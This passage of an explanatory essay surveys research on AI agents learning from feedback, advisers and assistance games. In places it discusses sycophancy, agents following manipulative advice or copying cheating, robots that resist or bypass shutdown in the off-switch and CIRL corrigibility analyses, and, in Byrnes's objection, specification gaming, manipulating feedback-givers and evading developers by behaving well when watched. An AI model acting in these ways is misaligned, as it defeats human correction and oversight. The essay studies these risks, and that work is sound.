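In a further experiment, the student also learned to predict the teacher's comments without seeing the solution. This is similar to the prediction loss that helped novices learn from experts in Goal Cycle, and Natasha Jaques worked on both. Here it helped the student work without a teacher. When the student criticised and then revised its own attempts, it did better than a student that received comments from a teacher that had the solution.

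### Feedback or just another try

A student that gets ten attempts will solve more problems than one that gets a single attempt, whatever the teacher says. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, measured the size of this effect. They had 13 open models, none specially trained to use feedback, each play both student and teacher in a protocol based on Klissarov and colleagues'.

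On Omni-MATH, ten attempts without feedback raised the proportion of problems solved by an average of 21 percentage points. With the best available teacher for each student, the rise was 37 points, so more than half of the improvement needed no teacher. Comments that a model wrote for itself added little to the gain from retrying without feedback.

*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) describes a related problem. Strong models asked to play students with a particular misconception usually switched to the right answer, even when the feedback was generic or addressed a different mistake. They appeared to be learning from the teacher, but they could have answered correctly without the feedback.

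The two DeepMind papers partly avoid this problem, because the models they compare had the same number of attempts and the same kind of feedback. But the original model's main failing in the transcripts was repeating the same answer, and a trained student may also have learned simply to stop doing that. Giving the trained students no feedback except "try again" would show how much of their advantage depends on what the teacher says.

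Results from Cupiał and colleagues support the idea that using feedback is a skill of its own. The choice of student explained between 77% and 96.5% of the variation in improvement across student-teacher pairs, while the choice of teacher explained between 1% and 12%. Models that solved similar numbers of problems at first could differ widely in how many more they solved after feedback.

The teacher's private information mattered most where the teacher would have struggled without it. On the language puzzles, students solved 20% of problems when the teacher did not know the answer and 46% when it did. In mathematics and programming the difference was small. An ordinary person talking to a model will often be like the teacher without the answer, able to see that something is wrong but not what the right answer is.

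### What changes when guidance comes in words

A demonstrator in GoalCycle3D could only show the agent what to do. A teacher that uses words can also say which step was wrong and why, and can respond to the mistake the student has just made. The student does not have to translate another body's movements into its own. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* notes that a right-or-wrong reward carries a single bit of information per attempt, while a full demonstration carries far more but is expensive to produce. Written feedback carries an amount in between, and users already give a great deal of it.

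In the ten video games of *Language and Experience*, verbal guidance led both people and simulated players to take fewer risks and make important discoveries sooner. People and simulated players also successfully passed knowledge to each other. The researchers built in the inference method that the simulated players used to combine advice with experience, so these players did not have to learn from reward that advice was useful.

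The students in the DeepMind experiments had also been trained on an enormous amount of human text, including explanations, corrections and arguments, before their first conversation with a teacher. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about whether an agent without any human data would learn to listen to people. They are better evidence that a model already trained on human text can become more responsive, or recover responsiveness it has lost. Cook and colleagues suggest that the usual training on single questions may weaken a model's ability to adapt in conversation.

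As in the grid worlds, the teacher can help the student earn the reward but cannot tell it that the reward is wrong or incomplete. Cook and colleagues suggest future work on subjective tasks and on users whose goals change during the conversation.

### A teacher that speaks only when the student is wrong

Every teacher in both papers was a language model with accurate information. Neither team tested human teachers, mistaken ones or misleading ones.

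The dialogues also ended as soon as the student was right, so a comment on an answer always meant that the answer was wrong. The student could therefore never lose reward by changing its answer whenever the teacher objected. The GoalCycle3D agent had been in the same position with an expert that was always right, and it later followed the anti-expert. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that their training could encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong, and leave the question for further study.

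*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes progressive sycophancy, in which a model gives in to an objection and changes a wrong answer to a right one, from regressive sycophancy, in which it changes a right answer to a wrong one. The DeepMind students had thousands of chances to practise progressive sycophancy but none to practise resisting the regressive kind. To find out what the students learned, researchers would have to object to their correct answers. Nobody seems to have published such a test of either method in 2026.

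*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of other models by Kim and Khashabi, who found that an objection sways a model more when it comes as the next message in a conversation than when the model sees both positions side by side. Detailed reasoning also made models more likely to give in, even when its conclusion was wrong. These findings are a concern here because a teacher's comment in these dialogues is a detailed objection that comes as the next message.

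*Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that how much a model may write before it answers also affects the balance between abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones. If the model can reason first, even an objection that contains no information can prompt it to find its own mistake. This may favour models like Gemini 2.5 Flash over the Gemma student, which did not reason at length.

#### Users who are honestly mistaken

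*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, including Jaques, 2026) studied how models respond when a user suggests a wrong answer in good faith. On 43 problems about shapes, a wrong suggestion reduced the accuracy of three leading models by 39% on average. Smaller models often repeated a wrong suggestion even when the researchers had picked it at random from the options in a multiple-choice question.

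Their remedy was to insert wrong answers into the questions during reinforcement learning, so that copying them earned no reward. When a user suggested a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, originally got 72% of a set of school science questions right. It got 14% right after ordinary reinforcement learning and 92% after training with inserted errors. The other two models they trained did not show this drop, but it shows that rewarding right answers does not by itself teach a model to resist a wrong suggestion.

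On much harder science questions, the same model's score rose from 8% after ordinary training to 28%, which is about what guessing would score on questions with four options. The model had stopped copying the user but still did not know the answer. The training also did not reliably help models correct their own mistakes over several turns, as the DeepMind students had learned to do. A model trained only on wrong suggestions might also learn to ignore good ones. The agents trained with noisy oracles avoided this because their demonstrator was right often enough to be worth copying.

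#### Advisers who mislead on purpose

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) has the closest thing to an anti-expert for language models. Its adviser, GPT-5, always had the solution and, depending on its instructions, either helped the agent or steered it away from the best choice. The study had only 24 tasks, in which the agents, six leading models, had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, pick a good offer from listings that included a scam, or choose the one code change that repaired a security flaw.

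Without advice, the models succeeded in about 70% of tasks. Good advice raised this by 20 points on average, and bad advice lowered it by 41. Models that did well without advice could still do worse with bad advice. Bad advice lowered Claude Opus 4.8's success rate by 75 points on the website task but only 10 on the code task.

The models could tell good advice from bad when asked. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated the helpful adviser's recommended actions at 0.54 on average and the misleading adviser's at −0.47. They apparently followed bad advice because they did not evaluate it. Similarly, the agents that copied their teammates' cheating did so despite being shown a written rule against it.

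Robinson and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a sentence warning that the advice might be manipulative, which recovered 18 points under bad advice. The second, a "vigilance harness", recovered 36. It asks the model three separate questions: what the adviser recommends, how good that action is (v, from −1 to 1), and what the model would do without advice. It also keeps a running estimate λ of how useful the adviser is. After each piece of advice it works out the probability P that the adviser is helpful, given v, and moves part of the way towards it:

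λ ← λ + 0.5 · |v| · (P − λ).

If the adviser and the model disagree, the harness follows the adviser only when λ is greater than τ, the model's own estimated success rate on such tasks.

Suppose τ is 0.7, λ starts at 0.5, and the model rates a good piece of advice at 0.5. Then P is 0.75 and λ rises to 0.56, so the harness still rejects the advice. In a task with a single decision, it would accept the advice only if the rating were above about 0.9. This helps to explain why the harness lowered performance under good advice by 17 points, removing most of the 20-point gain from that advice. The warning sentence lowered it by 16 points. With the harness, the models performed within about 4 points of their unaided level whether or not the adviser was honest, so the harness protected them from bad advice largely by stopping them from taking any advice.

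That may be a reasonable choice for an agent that reads messages from strangers, but it would be a poor one for an agent whose users need to correct it. The harness also evaluates advice by the model's own rating of the recommended action, so it gives the least weight to an adviser who has information the model lacks.

Models can do better when they have the facts about a partner's reliability. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) presents 324 scenarios in which a model makes three decisions about whether to rely on a partner, check its work or help it. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made all three correctly in 314 scenarios (97%), compared with 57% to 82% for the other six. A common mistake was to check too much. Claude Sonnet 5 checked in 29 of 32 scenarios where checking was not worthwhile. The instructions for each scenario gave the rules governing the partner's performance,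 but in an ordinary conversation a model has to work out how far to trust the other person.

#### Learning from real users

Evidence from real users comes mainly from methods that change a model's weights. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A model can often improve its answer once it has seen the user's next message, so the researchers compare the probabilities it gives to each word of its original answer with and without that message. They then train the model towards the probabilities it gives with the message, so that it answers from the start as it would with hindsight.

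This improved the models on standard tests of following instructions without harming their other abilities. It shows that ordinary users' replies contain usable guidance, even though they had no answer key and were not trying to teach. But the users had commented on earlier answers and could not respond to the model as it learned. A live test of the DeepMind students with such users would show whether they can also learn from people who are vague, change their minds or object to a correct answer.

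## Assistance games: people whose goals the agent does not know

In an assistance game, the agent's reward depends on what a person wants, which the agent has to work out from the person's behaviour. The demonstrators and teachers described so far could help an agent earn its reward, but could not change what it was rewarded for.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the standard definition of an assistance game. Before a person and a robot begin to play, chance picks a goal, θ, from a set of possible goals. Both players know the probability of each goal, but only the person sees which one was picked. At every step, both observe the state of the world, s, and choose actions, a_H for the person and a_R for the robot. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The robot's policy can depend on the states and actions it has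 seen, but not on θ.

The robot's aim is to bring about what the person wants. If it sees someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to bring that person coffee, not to want coffee itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an optimal robot needs only the current state and its belief, the probability it assigns to each possible goal, to choose its actions.

### One action and Bayes' rule

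Suppose the office robot finds a newspaper on a desk. The person sitting there has either finished with it or wants to keep it, and the robot starts with a probability of 0.9 for "finished". The person then folds the newspaper and puts it back on the desk. According to the robot's model of people, someone would do this 30% of the time after finishing with a newspaper and 90% of the time when keeping it. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the action under that goal, then divides by the total:

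P(finished | folds) = (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.27 / 0.36 = 0.75.

The robot earns 1 point for throwing away a newspaper the person has finished, loses 3 for throwing away one the person still wants, and earns nothing for leaving it alone. It can also ask, which loses 0.4 points for the interruption but always gets a correct answer. If p is the probability that the person has finished, throwing the newspaper away earns p − 3(1 − p) on average, and asking first earns p − 0.4.

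| What the robot has seen | p | Throw away | Ask | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Person folds it once | 0.75 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Person folds it three times | 0.25 | −2 | −0.15 | 0 |

At first the robot should throw the newspaper away. After one fold it should ask, and after three it should leave the newspaper alone without asking. (The last row treats the three folds as independent evidence.) The robot gets no direct reward for watching or asking, but both help it earn a reward it cannot see.

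The shared reward also gives the person a reason to teach. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, a person working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But after seeing two staples, the robot would make 90 more, worth 45.9. After seeing one of each, it would make 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.02 points and gains 4.1 from the robot's output. The most efficient performance is thus not always the best demonstration, but most expert bots offer only efficient performance.

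### A house the assistant cannot see

Early assistance games were tiny. The one that Woodward, Finn and Hausman tested with human partners had two possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

The game takes place in a simplified version of Minecraft, in a space 11 blocks long, 10 wide and 10 high. Only the person sees the plan of the house. The person and the assistant can both move, place blocks and break them, but they cannot talk. Both gain 1 point for each action that brings the structure a step closer to the plan, and lose 1 for each action that takes it a step further away. The houses come from a collection people built for an earlier study, and the researchers kept some back for testing.

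They first trained assistants with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, alongside a simulated person. Alone, the simulated person completed 71% of a house with 200 building actions. With a PPO assistant, it completed 72% with 203, and the assistant contributed nothing overall. Early in training, placing and breaking blocks usually lost points. This was the clearest pattern in the reward, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing, like the novices in Goal Cycle that stopped after one tile.

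The best of many PPO variants built 7% of the house. It earned reward only for its own blocks. The researchers warn that this change to the reward could be dangerous, because an assistant might gain by preventing the person from acting so that it could do the work itself.

#### Predicting the goal and planning with it

AssistanceZero, the method that worked, predicts the goal separately from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess by simulating many possible continuations before each move. AlphaZero can do this because it is given the rules and the winning condition. An assistant is given neither the person's next actions nor the correct blocks, so AssistanceZero trains a recurrent network to predict both. For every position in the space, the network estimates the probability of each block type in the finished house. It also suggests promising actions and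 estimates future reward.

Each simulated continuation then runs as follows:

1. The search picks an action for the assistant, favouring actions that look promising or that it has rarely tried.
2. It draws an action for the person from the network's prediction.
3. It works out the new state and averages the reward over the possible houses, Σ P(θ) R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), using the network's probabilities.
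4. When it reaches a situation it has not simulated before, it uses the network's estimate of the remaining reward and starts again from the present.

If the network assigns probability q to a particular block belonging in an empty space, placing it there earns q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 points on average. When q is below ½, the assistant does better to wait and see what the person does.

With this method, the same simulated person completed 80% of a house with 158 actions instead of 200, and the assistant built 27% of it. A version without memory contributed nothing, so the assistant evidently learned about each house in context. Adding a loss for predicting the goal to the best PPO variant reduced the assistant's share of the house from 7% to 3%. In Goal Cycle, a prediction loss was enough to make experts useful, but here the predictions helped only when the assistant planned with them.

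During training, the simulator gives the network the true house so it can learn from its wrong predictions. After training, the network receives neither the plan nor the reward, so the assistant can learn whether a block is right only from the person. The GoalCycle3D agent, by contrast, could check each guess against its last reward.

#### Simulated people

The assistant needed far more practice than real people could provide, so the researchers built eight simulated builders and compared them with recordings of five people. Two learned to build purely from reward. Three used behaviour cloning on the recordings, which covered only 18 sessions. The other three combined a cloned model with a search for actions that would also help finish the house. The table compares the main types with real people. A lower prediction error means the simulated builder better predicted what people did next when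 building alone.

| Builder | Prediction error | House built after 3 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only (PPO) | 12.23 | 79% | 100% |
| Reward only (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 82% | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 9% | 71% |
| Cloning with search | 1.98 | 26% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 95% |

The builders trained only on reward were much too fast, and the cloned ones were too slow because their small errors added up. Builders that combined the two methods came close to real people on both measures. When the researchers tested every assistant with every simulated builder, those trained with the reward-only builders did worst. Assistants that practise only with perfectly efficient partners apparently learn to expect behaviour that other partners do not show.

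#### Sixteen real builders

The final assistant trained with the combined model. For comparison, the researchers trained another assistant by imitation, first on simulated building sessions and then on recordings of an experienced player helping people. The combined model needed 245 actions when it worked alone. The imitating assistant reduced that by 4, and the AssistanceZero assistant reduced it by 66. The imitating assistant had only nine recorded sessions of human help to learn from, so this is weak evidence of how well imitation could work with plenty of data.

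Sixteen people then each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with each of the two assistants, and with an experienced human player, in varying order and without knowing which helper they had. They rated the human player's helpfulness at 4.0 out of 5, AssistanceZero's assistant at 3.1 and the imitating assistant at 1.7. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero's assistant than alone. Participants were impressed by how this assistant learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the others of the same kind.

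This is one of the few tests in which agents trained by reinforcement learning had to learn in context from live people. The assistant already knew how to build, so it was learning what the participants wanted built. However, the researchers gave the participants houses to build, taken from the same collection as the training houses, so the study does not show how the assistant would respond to someone who wanted a bridge, or who changed their mind halfway through.

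Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way, though they have only outlined the idea. One model would play a user with a task that the assistant cannot see, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would then have a reason to ask what the user wants, which the students in DeepMind's dialogues never had to do.

### When the assumptions are wrong

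The developers of an assistance game have to supply a distribution over the goals people might have and a model of how people act on them. The agent uses both to infer a person's goal by Bayes' rule, so an error in either can lead it to infer the wrong goal.

If an agent gives a goal a prior probability of zero, it can never infer that goal, whatever the person does. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulated a robot that receives orders, infers from them what the person cares about, and decides whether to obey. When its model was right and the person sometimes made mistakes, this robot did better than one that always obeyed. When the model left out features that mattered to the person, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When the model included irrelevant extra features, the robot obeyed more often and still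 did better than one that always obeyed. Developers should therefore err on the side of including too many possible goals.

Milli and colleagues also found a way for the robot to detect when its model is missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether each one, taken alone, makes sense under its model. If many do not, the model is probably incomplete and the robot goes on obeying. In the simulations, this helped when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

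The model of how people act can be wrong even if the list of goals is right. If the office robot assumed that people fold newspapers equally often whether or not they have finished with them, the fold would leave its belief at 0.9, and the robot would throw the newspaper away.

A robot can also go wrong by assuming that people act as though it were not there. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example in which one block stands on another, and a person and then a robot each add one more. One possible goal needs both new blocks at the side. The other needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the person wants both at the side and puts the first one there. If the robot's prior probability for this goal was b, it becomes

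b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b),

because someone with the other goal would have started at the side half the time. If b was below ⅓, the result is still below ½, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. The person cannot prevent this by starting on top, because the robot would then add a block at the side. A robot that starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong goal is beyond correction in this game.

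The robot can avoid this problem by treating the person's move as a signal. Someone who wanted one block in each place could have started on top without losing anything, so starting at the side should mean that the person wants both blocks there. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, with a perfectly rational partner, a robot that reasons this way can be corrected from any prior that isn't certain. They did not test the method with people, who may not realise that their moves are signals.

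### When the agent is sure

The best-known objection to assistance games is that an agent listens to people only while it is uncertain what they want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this mathematically. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide whether to switch it off. Let U be the action's value to the person, which the robot does not know. If the person always decides correctly, proposing has an expected value of E[max(U, 0)], while the better of the other two options has an expected value of max(E[U], 0). The first is never smaller, so the robot has no reason to disable its off switch.

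The advantage of deferring over acting can be very small, though. In the newspaper example, a robot that is 90% sure earns 0.6 by acting and 0.9 by letting the person decide, if deferring carries no penalty. At 99%, the figures are 0.96 and 0.99, and at 100% there is no difference. When the gap is this small, even a slight chance of human error can make acting the better choice. If the person mistakenly stops one good action in 20, the robot should still defer when it is 90% sure, but not when it is 99% sure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot should sometimes overrule people, and point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off.

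*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the resulting dispute between Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, where much of the work on assistance games began. The institute objects that an agent will stop deferring to people once it has learned all it can from them. It may even stop earlier. *The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

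An agent that really knows what people want may not need them to correct its goals. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a person may still know facts the robot lacks, and so may see that its plan would be disastrous. Correction is also needed when the agent is confident but wrong about what people want. In a comment, a co-author of *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* gives the example of an AI so convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream that it dismisses a request for chocolate as a failure to admit the truth.

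*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how much harm a programming error can do. In its example, a risky plan is worth either 2 or −50 points, with equal probability, and a safe plan is worth 1. In 10% of cases, the error reverses a sign, so the robot values the bad outcome at 54 and carries out the risky plan whatever the person recommends. The plan turns out badly in half of these cases, so the person loses 50 points 5% of the time. That is an average loss of 2.5 points, more than the game can ever earn. An off switch does not help if the robot decides whether to obey it. If shutdown is built in as a fixed rule, the person can earn 0.9 points on average, but a faulty robot will still bypass the switch if it finds a way to.

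Another reply is that perfect deference would be undesirable anyway. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* points out that a household robot that asked permission before touching each cup would be useless, and argues for one that asks when it is unsure. The post also shows that a robot may ignore a shutdown order because people have too few ways to answer. Suppose it has 100 rounds, one action worth −1 and another worth 1. If it proposes the first and the person switches it off, it learns only that this action was bad, and it can earn more by staying on and proposing the other. Letting the person answer "wait" as well as "switch off" removes the problem, since a shutdown order then means that no other action is worth trying.

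Neither reply helps much if the person's wishes change after the agent has become sure of them. AssistanceZero's assistant faced a new house in every episode, so it always began uncertain. An office robot might serve the same people for years. If it had become 99.9% sure that a colleague never keeps newspapers, three folds would lower its confidence only to 97%, and it would still throw the newspaper away without asking.

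An agent that expects a person's goals to change has reason to keep watching for new ones. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a repeated game in which the person's goal can change every round. Their methods guarantee that, over many rounds, the person and assistant together earn close to 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, unless a standard assumption in complexity theory is false. But the guarantee assumes that the person also follows a prescribed learning method, that the assistant sees the reward after every round, and that the assistant's behaviour does not influence what the person comes to want.

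## Does an agent keep attending to people once it can manage alone?

An assistant that has to find out what a person wants has a reason to watch that person. In most of the other environments, agents watched a demonstrator because it saved them time and helped them avoid penalties, and these benefits shrink as an agent becomes more capable. For example, the GoalCycle3D agent gained almost nothing from its expert once it could find the order of the spheres by experiment.

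### The price of watching

A simple model, offered only as an illustration, shows how the incentive changes. Suppose an agent loses S points on average, in wasted time and penalties, when it finds the right method alone. Watching a demonstrator costs c points, because the agent has to stay nearby and gets less of its own work done. The demonstrator is right with probability q. If a wrong demonstration only sends the agent back to its own search, the average cost of watching first is

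c + (1 − q)S,

which is less than S when c < qS. The table gives this cost for c = 2.

| Cost of searching alone (S) | Demonstrator right half the time | Right 90% of the time | Always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2 |

If searching deducts 10 points, an agent benefits from watching even a demonstrator who is wrong half the time. Watching saves no points if the deduction is 2, even when the demonstrator is always right.

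The agent does not do this calculation itself, but training has a similar effect because it reinforces whatever has earned more reward on average. A habit of watching people can outlast its usefulness if developers then freeze the weights, whereas continued training tends to gradually remove the habit once S falls below c/q.

### What environment designers can change

Designers can keep S high by hiding information, but how long this works depends on the kind of information. A four-digit door code has 10,000 possibilities, so a robot that tries them one at a time makes about 5,000 wrong guesses on average, however intelligent it is. Most hidden facts, such as the order of the spheres in GoalCycle3D, are easier to find. Hidden information therefore keeps people useful to a very capable agent only if it is arbitrary, like the code, and the agent cannot get it more easily elsewhere.

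Penalties for wrong guesses also raise S. But doubling the penalty has no net effect if the agent needs half as many guesses, and a heavy penalty can teach a beginner to avoid the task.

Harder tasks keep the agent attending to people for longer, until people can no longer do them. Even then, people can still be worth watching under the model, since q only has to exceed c/S. If the agent loses 100 points by searching and 2 by watching, a person who is right 3% of the time is still worth watching. This assumes that the agent can recognise a bad idea without losing points, and that people still have some good ideas it would not find quickly itself. Once people fall too far behind, designers could use earlier agents as demonstrators, but the new agents would then be attending to other agents instead of people.

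A capable agent benefits much more from guidance that is easier to take in than from more reliable demonstrators. With c = 2, raising q from 0.9 to 1 lowers the break-even value of S only from 2.2 to 2. If a person can say in a few words what would otherwise take an hour to watch, c might fall from 2 to 0.1, which lowers the break-even value to 0.11 at q = 0.9. An agent that is better than people at nearly everything would then still gain by listening to them, as long as they occasionally know something it does not.

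### When a copied mistake is expensive

So far, a wrong demonstration has cost the agent only the time it spent watching. If copying a mistake also costs D points, watching pays when

c + (1 − q)D < qS.

With q = 0.9 and c = 2, an agent that would lose 10 points by searching can accept a D of up to 70. If it improves until it would lose only 3 by searching, the limit falls to 7. A capable agent therefore has reason to be much more careful about whom it copies, even if the demonstrators are as good as before.

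Irreversible mistakes change the comparison between searching alone and copying a person, because the agent cannot go back and search again. Suppose such a mistake loses the agent 1,000 points, and happens in 5% of its own searches and 1% of the times it copies a person. If each search also takes 1 point and each act of copying takes 2, the agent loses an average of 51 points by searching alone and 12 by copying. High stakes can thus keep a fast learner attentive to people, but only while copying them is safer than searching alone. If the agent's own rate of irreversible mistakes falls to 0.5%, it loses an average of 6 points by searching alone and still loses 12 by copying.

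An agent also has to learn that the stakes are high. In a simulator it can fail thousands of episodes and start again, but outside one it may get no second attempt. Bhoopchand and colleagues list the absence of irreversible mistakes among the conditions for their method, so the GoalCycle3D results provide little evidence about tasks where mistakes can't be undone.

### Methods and wishes

An agent can in principle discover methods, such as the order of the spheres, the way to a diamond or the steps of a proof, without people, because it can test whether they work. What a particular colleague wants done with half-read newspapers is more like the door code. The agent can't learn it by studying paper or desks, and if it experiments, it can learn the answer only from the colleague's reaction.

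A very capable agent may have nothing left to learn from people about how to do things long before it has learned everything they want. People also keep wanting new things, because they change their minds and meet situations they had no opinion about before.

An agent benefits from knowing people's wishes only if its reward depends on that knowledge. Even then, wishes are partly predictable. If a robot guesses them correctly 95% of the time and loses 20 points for a wrong guess, certainty would save it only 1 point on average, so it will not ask when the penalty for asking is 2 points. Assistance games have the same difficulty when the agent becomes confident about a person's goals.

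An agent may also learn what people want from sources such as cameras or purchase records, without giving them any say. It would be attending to them very closely, but they would have no way to correct it.

### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) argue that agents should rely much less on people for methods. They say developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data that could improve a strong model, and that this data doesn't contain theorems and technologies that people haven't discovered yet. An agent's own experience becomes more informative as the agent improves. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

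They expect future agents to learn in one continuous stream over months or years, instead of in short episodes. These agents would act through many kinds of interface and plan with their own models of the world.

Developers often train language models on what Silver and Sutton call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an answer before anyone has tried it. An agent trained this way cannot discover strategies that the expert underrates. They propose basing the reward on consequences instead, such as exam results or a patient's resting heart rate. People can report consequences too. Someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it was good, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe. Silver and Sutton point out in a footnote that a dog learns entirely from experience, but people are part of that experience.

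The proposal thus drops people as judges of methods and keeps them as a source of information about what they want. It also lets users steer the agent. A neural network would combine signals from the world into a reward, and feedback from the user would adjust the combination. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of signals g₁, g₂ and so on:

r = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …

For a user who wants to get fitter, the signals might be heart rate, sleep and steps. At the lower level, the agent learns the policy π_w that earns the most reward under the current weights w. At the upper level, the system chooses the weights whose policy gets the best feedback. If the user reports being exhausted, the system might lower the weight on steps and raise the weight on sleep. Silver and Sutton hope that, this way, a small amount of human data could guide a large amount of independent learning.

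An agent can have a reason to attend to people even when it doesn't need their help. For example, a fitness agent that knows far more about exercise than its user still has to find out how the user feels.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents which act for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that agents may be harder to interpret if they move away from human ways of thinking. But they also say that an agent that keeps learning could notice that it is causing distress and change its behaviour, and that users could correct a bad reward step by step. They compare this to the way people set one another goals and revise them, and add that it does not guarantee perfect alignment.

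### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on aligning reinforcement-learning agents, agrees in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that powerful AI will probably consist of such agents, but he thinks the reward proposal would produce dangerous ones.

The first problem is specification gaming. An agent rewarded for the steps a fitness tracker records could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for a user's Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. Human feedback does not remove the problem, because an agent could earn good feedback by pressuring or manipulating the person giving it.

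According to Byrnes, adjusting the weights does not help either if every available combination of signals leads to dangerous behaviour. The upper level can choose only among the policies π_w, a set Byrnes calls a "100-dimensional snake pit". The argument depends on how well an agent maximises its reward. A weak agent rewarded for steps will suggest a walk because it cannot do anything worse.

The second problem is with how developers correct agents over time. They now train an agent, see what it does wrong, change the reward or the environment, and try again. Byrnes expects this to keep working, and to make money, for a while. It stops working when an agent can plan well enough to treat its developers' corrections as an obstacle. Such an agent might behave well while they are watching and make copies of itself elsewhere. Some plans also do damage before any feedback can arrive.

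Under the cost model, a capable agent can get good feedback either by learning what a person wants or by influencing the person. If influencing people is easier, the agent will keep attending to them, but in order to control what they report.

*Foom & Doom 2* (2025), a later post by Byrnes, adds that developers write reward functions in code, not in natural language, so they cannot just tell the agent what they mean. A reward function can contain a trained network that interprets language, as Silver and Sutton's might. Byrnes replies that the agent can still game such a function by looking for inputs that the network misjudges.

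#### Replies

Sutton and Byrnes exchanged replies on X. Sutton had already questioned whether alignment should always be the aim. At a 2023 event that Rifat describes in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that granting advanced AI agents autonomy may one day be desirable, and even necessary. His argument is about what people should want from AI, and it does not answer the technical objection.

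On a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver suggested that an agent whose overall goal was human well-being would notice people's distress if it made too many paperclips, and would adjust what it was optimising. He did not claim to have the answers and called for a great deal more research. Byrnes responds that nobody knows how to write a reward function that gives an agent this overall goal.

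A reader of the post argued, more hopefully, that if gaming the reward also spoils an agent's useful work, companies may have to solve the problem before they can build very capable agents. Byrnes answered that a company could give a person a reward button to press only when a project has clearly succeeded, such as when the profits are in the bank. This would be enough to train a profitable agent, but it would fail once the agent could seize the button.

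Byrnes's argument is strongest against the idea that feedback alone is enough. Silver and Sutton's step-by-step correction works only if mistakes are reversible and people remain free to report them, and they do not show how to secure either condition. It is much less certain how soon an agent could defeat people's attempts to correct it. None of the agents in the social-learning experiments came near the planning ability Byrnes has in mind.

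### What Silver and Sutton did next

Silver left DeepMind and started Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build superintelligence by reinforcement learning. In April 2026, it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company has since hired four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues, including Junhyuk Oh to run its reinforcement learning.

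Ineffable Intelligence intends to use even less human data than AlphaProof did. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin's announcement for the investment firm Sequoia Capital, describes a system with "No pre-training. No imitation." The system is meant to learn everything from the consequences of its own actions "in a world built to teach it".

WIRED's 2026 article *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* adds that this world will consist of simulations where agents pursue goals and collaborate. Silver was reluctant to say what they would look like. Agents could still learn socially even if imitation learning were ruled out, because designers could put demonstrators into the simulations and let the agent discover whether watching them helps. But if the other agents are all learners like itself, the agent will have no particular reason to attend to people.

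Asked about safety, Silver told WIRED that simulations let developers see how an agent behaves towards others, including lesser intelligences. This would be a useful test, particularly if the agent gained nothing by treating the weaker ones well. If it had been rewarded for cooperating with them, its good behaviour would show only that it had learned behaviour that earned reward.

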